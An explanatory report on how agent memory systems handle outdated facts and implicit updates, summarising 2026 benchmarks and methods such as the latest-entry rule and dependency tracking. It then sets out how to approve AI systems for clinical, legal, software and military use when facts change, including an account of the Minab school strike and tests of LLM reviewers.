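An *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, often across many sessions. Each session starts with an empty context, so the agent's software keeps notes between them. A typical system works like this:

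1. After a message or session, a model picks out facts worth keeping and writes them as short notes.
2. The software compares each new note with the stored ones, then adds it or uses it to replace an old one.
3. When the user asks something later, a search adds the most similar notes to the context.

Other systems keep one summary and have a model rewrite it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory uses a background process to build such a summary from past chats.

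Suppose a user lived in Paris for years and moved to Lyon last month. The agent may have twenty notes that say the user lives in Paris and one that says Lyon. A request for "a dentist near my home" matches all of them about equally well, so the agent's search may return only notes about Paris.

### Updates that nobody states

A user who says "I moved to Lyon" is making an explicit update. An update is implicit when a new event makes an old note invalid but the user doesn't say so. For example, the move also invalidates a note that the user takes the Paris Métro to work. Sometimes a note becomes outdated just because time passes. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later gets more suggestions for Singapore. According to figures quoted in *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), success on OpenAI's own test of time-sensitive memory rose from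 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, tests implicit updates with 400 expert-checked scenarios. Each scenario places an old fact and a later conflicting event in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In some scenarios the event changes the same attribute as the old fact. In others it changes a different attribute that the old fact depends on, as when a move changes someone's commute.

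Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly about the old fact, one assumes it is still true, and one asks for practical help that should reflect the change. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

| System | Same attribute: direct / premise / practical | Different attribute: direct / premise / practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 8.7 |
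| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 4 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| LightMem (notes, with GPT-4o-mini) | 53 / 1 / 24 | 22 / 1 / 8 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem (notes, with GPT-4o-mini) | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked directly, but often accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. All these models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

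LightMem's errors began when it wrote its notes. When new evidence arrived, the old note was among the three closest stored notes in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. For direct questions, its search ranked the old evidence first 88% of the time and the new evidence first 5%.

CUPMem, a system from the researchers who built the STALE benchmark, has a model check older notes whenever new evidence arrives, including notes about other attributes that the change might affect. This helped most with questions that assumed the old fact. CUPMem remained well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests, but it used a much weaker model. *TRACE* (2026) later ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on a small part of STALE. CUPMem scored about 82% in one group of 20 episodes, counting an episode that never finished as wrong.

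STALE has no unchanged controls, so the results don't show how often CUPMem would discard a note that was still correct.

### When a model rewrites its own summary

Patel studied agents that have to fit everything into one summary of at most 300 characters. The agent reads one session at a time, rewrites the summary, and never sees the earlier sessions again. The test has 78 questions about facts that changed during real conversations.

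| Model | Whole conversation in context | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Stronger models didn't close the gap. Allowing a longer summary didn't help either, at least for GPT-4.1-mini on a subset of 25 questions. Its accuracy fell from 68% with about two sessions to 28% with about 48, and stayed at 28% when the summary's length limit rose to about 7,150 characters. The longer summary corrected four answers but made four others wrong, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

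Ordinary forgetting could explain much of the gap that Patel attributes to difficulty with updates. GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved, rather than giving an outdated location. The experiment has no unchanged facts for comparison, so it can't show whether changed facts are harder to keep than others.

Patel also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 2,000 generated conversations, rewarding it for giving the current answer. On the 78 real questions, its correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This suggests the skill can transfer from artificial to real conversations, but the gain was only six questions in one training run. The run didn't use the available penalty for outdated answers, so the model may only have learned to keep more facts.

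Repeated rewriting can also damage useful notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that rewrote its notes in place was 43.2% accurate, compared with 50.0% when it only added notes and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. Those notes were lessons about solving problems rather than facts about a user, but both results support keeping the original records.

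### What an old note does beside the new one

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how much harm old notes do when the current one is also present. The benchmark has 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. The store receives each version of a fact in order, and each question is about the current one. Murshed used 424 facts to tune the methods and 468 to test them.

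Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Murshed then gave the top five notes from each method to two models, with and without each note's year.

| Notes in the context | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates / dates | GLM-4.6, no dates / dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar notes | 46.4% | 55.8% / 95.9% | 61.1% / 95.7% |
| Most similar notes, with the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% / 95.7% | 67.7% / 94.4% |
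| All versions of the fact, newest first | 98.9% | 32.7% / 98.3% | 68.4% / 95.7% |
| Only the latest version | 98.9% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 97.9% / 97.2% |

The last two methods returned the same first note for every question, so only the notes below it can explain the difference in answers. Without dates, leaving the old versions in the context lowered Qwen's accuracy by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. The two methods would receive equal scores if only the top result were scored.

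A person given two undated notes about Sagan's team couldn't tell which was current either, so the large gap reflects the missing dates as much as a weakness in the models. Showing the year takes almost no effort and removed almost all of the gap, but it only helps if the years are right.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found that old notes can lower accuracy even when their order is clear. They gave models numbered statements and explained that a higher number meant a newer fact. In one test, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 100 questions using statements from a keyword search. The newest relevant statement was always among the results, but accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the amount of retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens.

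A further test compared two sets of four statements for each of 74 questions. One set contained the current fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old version of the fact. With the first set, Qwen2.5 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 both answered every question correctly. With the old version present, Qwen2.5 was right only 44.6% of the time and Qwen3 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old answer.

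Retrieval therefore needs to leave out the old version of a note as well as find the current one. The effect may be larger or smaller for an agent's notes about a user, because many of the old statements were true in the real world and the new ones were invented. For example, *The Marriage of Figaro* is reattributed from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The models accepted Kyd when the old statement was absent, so their training alone didn't cause the errors, but it probably made the models more likely to rely on the old statement when it was present.

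### Letting the model judge, or using the latest entry

One remedy is to keep all the notes and have the model work out which is current. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to write out the history of each relevant value before answering and gives it rules such as "later supersedes earlier". On 60 questions from the paper's benchmark, StateMemBench, this prompt raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six storage systems. A prompt of similar length without the history or rules produced part of that gain, leaving 15 to 32 points that the history and rules can explain.

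The *latest-entry rule* is simpler. Software files each note under an item, such as "home city", and uses only the newest note for that item. Suppose an agent has these five notes from 2026:

| Written | Note |
|---|---|
| January 12 | Lives in Paris |
| March 3 | Home is a flat in Paris |
| April 20 | Still lives in Paris |
| June 8 | Home city is Paris |
| September 1 | Moved to Lyon |

The rule correctly gives Lyon, while counting the notes would give Paris by four to one. No model has to weigh the notes against each other.

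Several experiments support the rule in cases like this one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, applied it to lists of numbered facts from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench. The rule scored 94% on questions that needed one fact, compared with 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the whole list. On similar questions in *TEPA* (2026), the rule scored 89.0%, while keeping every note scored 58.3%. *MemTxn* (2026) found that hiding old versions raised six models' scores on a measure of word overlap by 15 to 23 points.

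All three used MemoryAgentBench, which defines the newest statement as correct. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions out of 800 whose official answer depended on an overwritten statement. In one, a later statement changes India's capital to Grosseto, but the official answer is still New Delhi.

Real notes don't come with a guarantee that the newest is right. Here the rule fails:

| Written | Note | Source | Period it describes |
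|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Lives in Paris | User | From 2023 |
| June 8 | Still lives in Paris | User | From 2023 |
| September 1 | Moved to Lyon | User | From September 2026 |
| September 20 | Lived in Lille as a student | User | 2012–2015 |
| October 4 | Probably lives in Marseille | Agent's guess, after a question about ferries there | Unknown |

The latest entry is the guess about Marseille. Deleting it doesn't solve the problem, because the next most recent note is about Lille, where the user lived years ago. The software needs the last two columns to find the right city. It can ignore guesses when the user has stated the fact, keep the notes whose period includes the date in question, and choose the one whose period began last. That gives Lyon for October 2026 and Paris for June 2026, as long as nobody has deleted the notes about Paris.

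The guess is weak under the change-rate model. If people stay in a city for five years on average, the chance of another move between September 1 and October 4 is about 1.8%. Even if Marseille were the only possible destination, the evidence would have to be about 55 times as likely after a move as without one to make the user equally likely to be in Marseille or Lyon. A question about ferries is much weaker evidence than that, but a plain statement from the user would probably be enough.

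### Where the latest-entry rule breaks down

Notes can arrive out of order, as when an agent reads a user's old emails after a recent chat. Murshed simulated this by having the current version of some facts arrive before the version it replaced. A store that kept whichever note arrived last ranked the current version first for 97.2% of facts when everything arrived in order, 87.5% when a tenth of the facts were out of order, and 48.6% when half were. Replacing a note only when the new one had a later date kept the figure at 97.2%. But this fix depends on accurate dates, and the figure fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled them.

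The software also has to recognise that two notes are about the same item. In Murshed's test, a store that looked for a person's full name ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", that share fell to 16.9%. Approximate name matching raised it to 71.4%, and applying the same matching to the question raised it further to 83.1%.

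Sometimes nothing shows which of two notes is right. In *MoM* (2026), two reports placed an object in different locations, with no indication of which was newer or more reliable. An agent following the latest-entry rule would pick one and present it with confidence. The MoM system instead stored both, flagged the disagreement, and was right 97.9% of the time once a later event settled the question. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more cautious rule for agents that share notes. This rule made 67.8% fewer wrong replacements on one test, and 45.3% fewer on another, than always keeping the latest entry, partly because it left more conflicts undecided.

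A memory store can also correctly label a note as outdated but not use the label when searching. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, an open-source memory system, marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. Ranking the valid facts first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### Tracking which notes depend on which

The latest-entry rule can't handle most implicit updates, because the new entry and the one it invalidates are about different items. "Moved to Lyon" replaces the home city but leaves "takes the Métro to work" as the latest entry about the commute.

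Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this by storing links between notes. Suppose the home city supports a note about the commute, and the agent used that note to recommend a travel pass. When the user moves, PACMI does the following:

1. A model compares the new evidence with existing notes and marks the Paris address as superseded.
2. Software follows the links, marking the commute as needing verification and the travel pass recommendation as historical only.
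3. The search favours current notes for questions about the present and old ones for questions about the past.
4. Before answering, a model checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true, and adds a correction to the prompt if it does.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one that contained an outdated assumption. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, while the best alternative, which linked related notes without tracking whether they were still valid, made 29. Nearly all the difference came from the questions with an outdated assumption. A method that rewrote old notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had erased the answers.

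The result is weaker evidence for tracking dependencies than it seems. Without the check for outdated assumptions and the correction it adds, the system made 50 errors on the 100 questions of that type, while the full system made 3. Turning off only the step that follows the links raised the total from 3 errors to 11, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Each case had six old notes, so the model usually saw the new evidence even without that step. Following the links might help more in a larger store of notes.

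PACMI also received the correct links in advance, whereas a real agent would have to work them out. Fan and colleagues came closer to this with StateMem, in which a model records the links as it writes the notes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, marking replaced notes raised accuracy on StateMemBench from 17.4% to 29.8%. Following the links made little difference. The full system scored 36.3% with that step and 37.3% without it, while a smaller Qwen model scored 23.3% with it and 22.2% without it. In long conversations, the step lowered DeepSeek's score by 12.5 points on questions whose old answer was still right, because it cast doubt on too many notes.

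Most agents can therefore reasonably start by keeping the original notes with their dates and sources, applying the corrected latest-entry rule, and checking questions for outdated assumptions. The check adds at most one model call per question, and an operator can skip it when the search returns no replaced notes. Links are worth testing for items that many others depend on, such as a home address or an employer.

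Tests of such an agent should include, as controls, notes that are still true and would be dangerous to lose. For example, the agent should keep a note about a user's penicillin allergy when it records their move to Lyon.

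## Approving a system for decisions when conditions change

Before a clinician, lawyer, official, engineer or commander relies on a system's answers, someone has to decide whether it is fit for that use. An average test score is a poor basis for approval, because each decision depends on a few particular facts and the system may be months behind on one of them. The approver needs answers to five questions:

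1. Which facts does the decision depend on? A prescription, for example, depends on the drug's approval, the current guideline and the patient's allergies.
2. How often does each of those facts change?
3. Who records a change, and where?
4. How long does the new record take to reach the system?
5. What does the system do when it can't tell whether its record is current?

Delays add up. Suppose a regulator withdraws a drug's approval, a guideline committee removes the drug six months later, and the system rebuilds its index once a month. The system could then recommend the drug for up to seven months after the withdrawal. If facts of one kind change at a rate $h$ and the total delay is $d$, the share of records that are out of date at any moment is

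$$1 - e^{-hd}$$

For facts that last five years on average, a seven-month delay leaves 11% of the records out of date, while a one-month delay leaves 1.7%. Getting data on withdrawals directly from the regulator would probably help more here than a better model.

### Clinical guidance

The European Association of Urology's 2025 guideline dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how outdated knowledge leads to bad advice. A model may stage a cancer by outdated rules, which changes the treatment plan, or recommend a treatment that guidelines no longer support. It may also justify the old advice with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. This last error is hard to spot because a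 clinician who checks the citation will find a real guideline. The answer should therefore show which edition it relies on and whether a later one exists.

Guidelines also differ between countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on US medical text may default to US conventions, so a hospital elsewhere could get advice that is current but wrong for its patients.

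To find out why a model gives outdated advice, a tester can use the three conditions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026). In the first, the model gets only the clinical topic. In the second, it also gets the earlier recommendation and its year. In the third, it gets the earlier recommendation and supporting evidence from the updated guideline, with the year of each. The prompt never includes the new recommendation, so the model can't copy it.

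If a model fails even with the new evidence, it has trouble using evidence, and a better document store won't be enough. If it succeeds only with the new evidence, improving the store is the priority. If it answers correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the earlier recommendation, the old text has displaced a correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that this can happen even to strong models, in their case GPT-5.5.

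The old and new recommendations have to answer the same clinical question. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) requires the same disease, patient population, severity and decision point, and rejects pairs that merely overlap. For example, it doesn't pair advice on "complicated diverticulitis" with advice on a pelvic abscess that doctors have drained through the skin. Without this rule, a test could mark an answer as outdated when it is still right for a different group of patients.

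### Amended and repealed law

Most legal benchmarks can't show whether a system will cope with amended law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark for questions about law over time, audits 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concludes that every reported score reflects current law, even when the questions come from past court decisions. *Asking For An Old Friend* gives a German example. GerLayQA, a set of real questions with lawyers' answers, leaves out pairs whose cited statutes had been amended. This is a sensible way to keep the answer key correct, but it removes the questions an approver most needs.

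The problem is common in Thai law. *NitiBench+* found that 567 pieces of legislation, 55% of those it counted, amended or repealed existing statutes. Over 25% of the sections cited in an earlier benchmark by the same developers, built on 2024 statutes, have been amended. Some of those amendments may not affect the point in question, so the share of wrong answers could be much lower.

*NitiBench+* also found that most of the court decisions it examined cite law that has since changed. It counts a decision as affected if any section it cites has changed, so the share of affected decisions can be much higher than the share of changed sections. If each section had a 20% chance of having changed, independently of the others, a decision citing five sections would have a 67% chance of citing at least one that had changed. The same is true of a system's advice, so a test of single facts will understate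 the risk for decisions that depend on several.

Good legal reasoning doesn't stop a system from relying on outdated law. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) describes VLegal-Bench, a Vietnamese benchmark that covers multi-step inference, numeric thresholds and chains of exceptions. A system could handle all of these correctly and still reach the wrong result because it used last year's threshold. The same paper cites earlier work in which models classified compliance cases accurately but gave irrelevant or invented provisions as their reasons. A tester should therefore score the system's conclusion separately from the version of the law it cites.

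Having a language model work out the current text from the original statute and its amendments is also risky. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some of the errors may be trivial, but an official consolidated text is a much safer source where one exists.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* proposes a stricter test. For each version of a provision that the system returns, it must identify the legal event that brought that version into force and any event that ended or suspended it. Identifying these events gives a lawyer something specific to check, which a date attached to the text does not.

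### Deprecated software

A function is *deprecated* when its maintainers advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of the relevant model outputs across eight Python libraries.

Models also have trouble writing code for a particular version of a library. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a benchmark of 116 such problems on which GPT-4o scored only 39.9%, even with ten attempts at each. On a later version of the benchmark, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), the best models succeeded 48% to 51% of the time. These figures predate the strongest coding models of late 2026, which may do much better.

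Web search doesn't always solve the problem. In one *GitChameleon 2.0* case, a coding assistant had to compute a mathematical function using an older version of the PyTorch library. Only newer versions include that function, so the code had to call another library, SciPy. The assistant failed even though it could search for the right call.

Software has a large advantage over medicine and law because engineers can run the code. Testing it against the exact versions in use will expose many errors within minutes. Deprecated functions often still run, though, so the tests should treat deprecation warnings as failures. If the replacements for these functions are known, a program can substitute them after the model writes the code.

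*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* raises the earlier question of whether a model that chooses the version itself picks one that is secure and installable. A test that always specifies the version doesn't measure this. If the system chooses its own dependencies, the approver should check those choices against a current list of known vulnerabilities.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

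Press accounts largely agree that the targeting information was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, describes 2013 satellite images in which the school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the compound, and a separate entrance for the school. A surveillance tool detected the change, but the finding never reached the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators also found that an analyst's note had been missed and that some systems did not exchange information.

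According to CNN's sources, the database displayed alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

The role of AI is much less clear. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor summarises media reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. But the former officials and other sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attribute the error to the people who compiled the target list. Albergotti describes the role of Anthropic's Claude in Maven as scanning and summarising documents. Just Security reports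 that officials have said an error by an AI-assisted targeting system is unlikely.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti also writes that Maven can suggest and help rank targets, but adds that the compound in Minab was probably already on a list the US military had compiled over decades.

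An officer from outside US Central Command reportedly submitted an initial report in April, but the Pentagon had not released any findings about the cause by November 26. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime.

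There is fairly good evidence that the database was outdated, but these accounts contain no evidence that a language model weighed old and new evidence badly. None of them describes a model that had both the old entry and the newer images and preferred the old entry. A model that received only the old entry could have failed even if it weighed evidence perfectly.

A separate claim is that people relied too much on AI. O'Connor quotes a former US official who argues that when a system proposes targets faster, reviewers have less time for each one. Albergotti, by contrast, suggests that software comparing old and new images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Both arguments are plausible, but there isn't enough published evidence to tell how much either longer reviews or these checks would have helped.

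The case also shows that old records can be unreliable even when sites rarely change use. If sites changed use only once in fifty years on average, 18% of ten-year-old entries would still be wrong.

### A second model as reviewer

Many systems use a second language model to check answers before users see them. In their November 2026 study of such reviewers, Shah and colleagues took 48 cases in which one internet technical standard replaced another and wrote three answers for each. The first wrongly cites the old standard after it was replaced. The second correctly cites the new standard, and the third correctly cites the old one for a date before the replacement. They matched each set with a fourth answer, also correct, that cites an older standard that a later document updated but did not replace.

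The correct answers show whether a reviewer is relying on a shortcut. A reviewer that objects to every old document would catch all the outdated citations, but it would also wrongly object to the old standard at the earlier date. A reviewer that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists would fail on the updated standards.

The figures below, all out of 48, compare reviewers that saw only the texts of the two documents with reviewers that also had a complete record of replacements.

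| Reviewer | Outdated citations caught, texts only | Caught with complete record | Updated standards wrongly flagged, texts only | Wrongly flagged with complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 48 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 48 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 47 | 6 | 0 |

A complete record helps a lot, but a simple program that looks up each citation in it would catch all 48 and raise no false alarms. A language model is therefore useful mainly where the record has gaps, but the earlier results show that models often trust an incomplete record.

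Those results suggest running the lookup and the model separately. With half the entries missing, a lookup catches 24 of the 48 outdated citations. If the model is given only the texts, and the software flags an answer when either one finds a problem, the two would catch 47 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. With the incomplete record in their prompts, GPT-5.5 caught 33, Gemini 25, Claude 33 and Gemma 23. The drawback of separate checks is the higher rate of false alarms shown in the texts-only column.

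When an answer cited an old standard for the earlier date, Claude objected in 3 of 48 cases and the other three models never did. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for the earlier date. Judged only by its catch rate, it would have looked as good as the leading models. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the false alarms to 5 without reducing the number of outdated citations it caught.

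Reviewers also raise objections unrelated to dates. Given only the texts, the four models objected to 10 to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but almost never claimed that the standard had been replaced. The questions may have provoked these objections, because they used the old standard's title. An operator should count these objections separately, since each one that reaches a person still takes up that person's time.

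The reviewers may do worse on contracts and regulations. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, whereas a contract amendment often looks little like the original agreement. In the other 15 pairs, GPT-5.5 caught 13 outdated citations, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Shah and colleagues also tried their method on Indian rooftop-solar rules, but the answer key failed their quality checks, so they drew no conclusions from that test. The main study covers only cases where one document replaces another entirely, not partial amendments, which are common in law.

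### What a reviewer costs

A hypothetical service answers 10,000 questions a day, and 3% of them concern a recent change. The system gives outdated answers to 20% of that 3%, which makes 60 errors a day. All its other answers are correct. A reviewer catches 70% of the outdated answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Outdated answers caught | 42 |
| Outdated answers missed | 18 |
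| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 497 |
| All flags | 539 |

Only one flag in 13 marks a real error. At three minutes each, checking the flags would take 27 hours of staff time a day. Staff may also start to dismiss flags if 12 out of 13 are false alarms.

The reviewer prevents 42 errors but raises 497 false alarms, so using it is worthwhile only if an outdated answer does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true for drug doses but probably not for restaurant opening hours.

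The reviewer raises far fewer false alarms if it receives only questions about facts that can change. Suppose a program selects 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, including all 300 about recent changes. The reviewer still catches 42 errors but raises only 47 false alarms, so nearly half its flags are correct. If the program misses a tenth of the questions about recent changes, 22 errors get through instead of 18.

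Improving the original system is better still where possible. Halving its rate of outdated answers prevents 30 errors a day without adding false alarms. The reviewer is then less useful, because it still raises almost 500 false alarms but catches only 21 errors.

An operator also can't assume that the 5% rate will hold. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 1 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but 8 of the 48 that cited an updated one. At those rates, it would wrongly flag 5% of correct answers if a fifth of them cited updated documents, and more if the share were higher.

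### Acceptance tests

The approver should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and test the whole system with its real prompts, document store and reviewer:

1. Ask about recent changes in the field, and count outdated answers separately from other errors and refusals.
2. Ask about comparable facts that did not change, and about documents that a later one updated but did not replace.
3. Ask some of the same questions for a date before the change.
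4. Remove the current document from a copy of the store. The system should decline or refer the question, not give the old answer with confidence.
5. Delete some entries from the record of replacements, and see how many outdated citations now get through.
6. When a real change occurs, measure the time until the system gives the new answer.
7. Watch what users do with a warning. If they can dismiss it with one click, assume that some will.

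A small test can't support a strong claim about how rarely a system gives outdated answers. If the system gives no outdated answers to 300 questions about changed facts, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that the facts are independent. If it gives three outdated answers, the same claim would need about 775 questions. Addresses changed by a single reform aren't independent, so 300 of them count for much less than 300 separate changes.

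### Expiry dates and retesting

Each record needs an expiry date, after which the system can't use it until someone or something has checked it again. The change-rate model gives a starting point. To keep the chance that a record has become outdated below $\varepsilon$, the longest interval between checks is

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{h}$$

| Average life of the fact | Longest interval for a 1% risk | Longest interval for a 5% risk |
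|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 hours | 1.6 days |
| 1 year | 4 days | 19 days |
| 5 years | 18 days | 3 months |
| 30 years | 110 days | 18 months |

Nobody can check every 30-year fact by hand three times a year, but software can compare records with an official register every night. If the date of a change is known in advance, as with an election or a new law taking effect, the record should expire on that date, even if the table allows longer.

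Approval should expire. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its prompts, the search software or the sources, and after a major event such as a new guideline edition or an administrative reform. The operator should also check any source that stops sending updates, because the system's answers would look the same whether nothing had changed or the connection had broken.

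### When to decline or refer

A system should answer only when it is likely enough to be right, and how likely depends on the stakes. Count a right answer as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of $c$, and a referral to a person as a cost of $r$. Answering is then better than referring when the probability of being right exceeds

$$\frac{c - r}{1 + c}$$

Take $r = 0.2$. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, the threshold is 0.80, and the system can name the new mayor after one good report, because that report gives a probability of 0.87. If the penalty is 50, the threshold is 0.98, and the system should refer the question or look for a second independent report, which would raise the probability above 0.99. The probability should be based on the age and reliability of the sources, because a model can give an outdated answer with high confidence.

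The system should refer a case to a person, whatever the estimated probability, if a consequential decision depends on an expired record that the system can't refresh, or if two authoritative sources disagree and nothing shows which one is current. That person needs both answers, their dates and sources, and the name of the office that keeps the official record.

People will sometimes have good reason to proceed despite a warning. The software should require them to enter their name and reason, and keep a record of both. If a mistake could kill people, the software shouldn't allow an override until someone has checked the fact against a current source.
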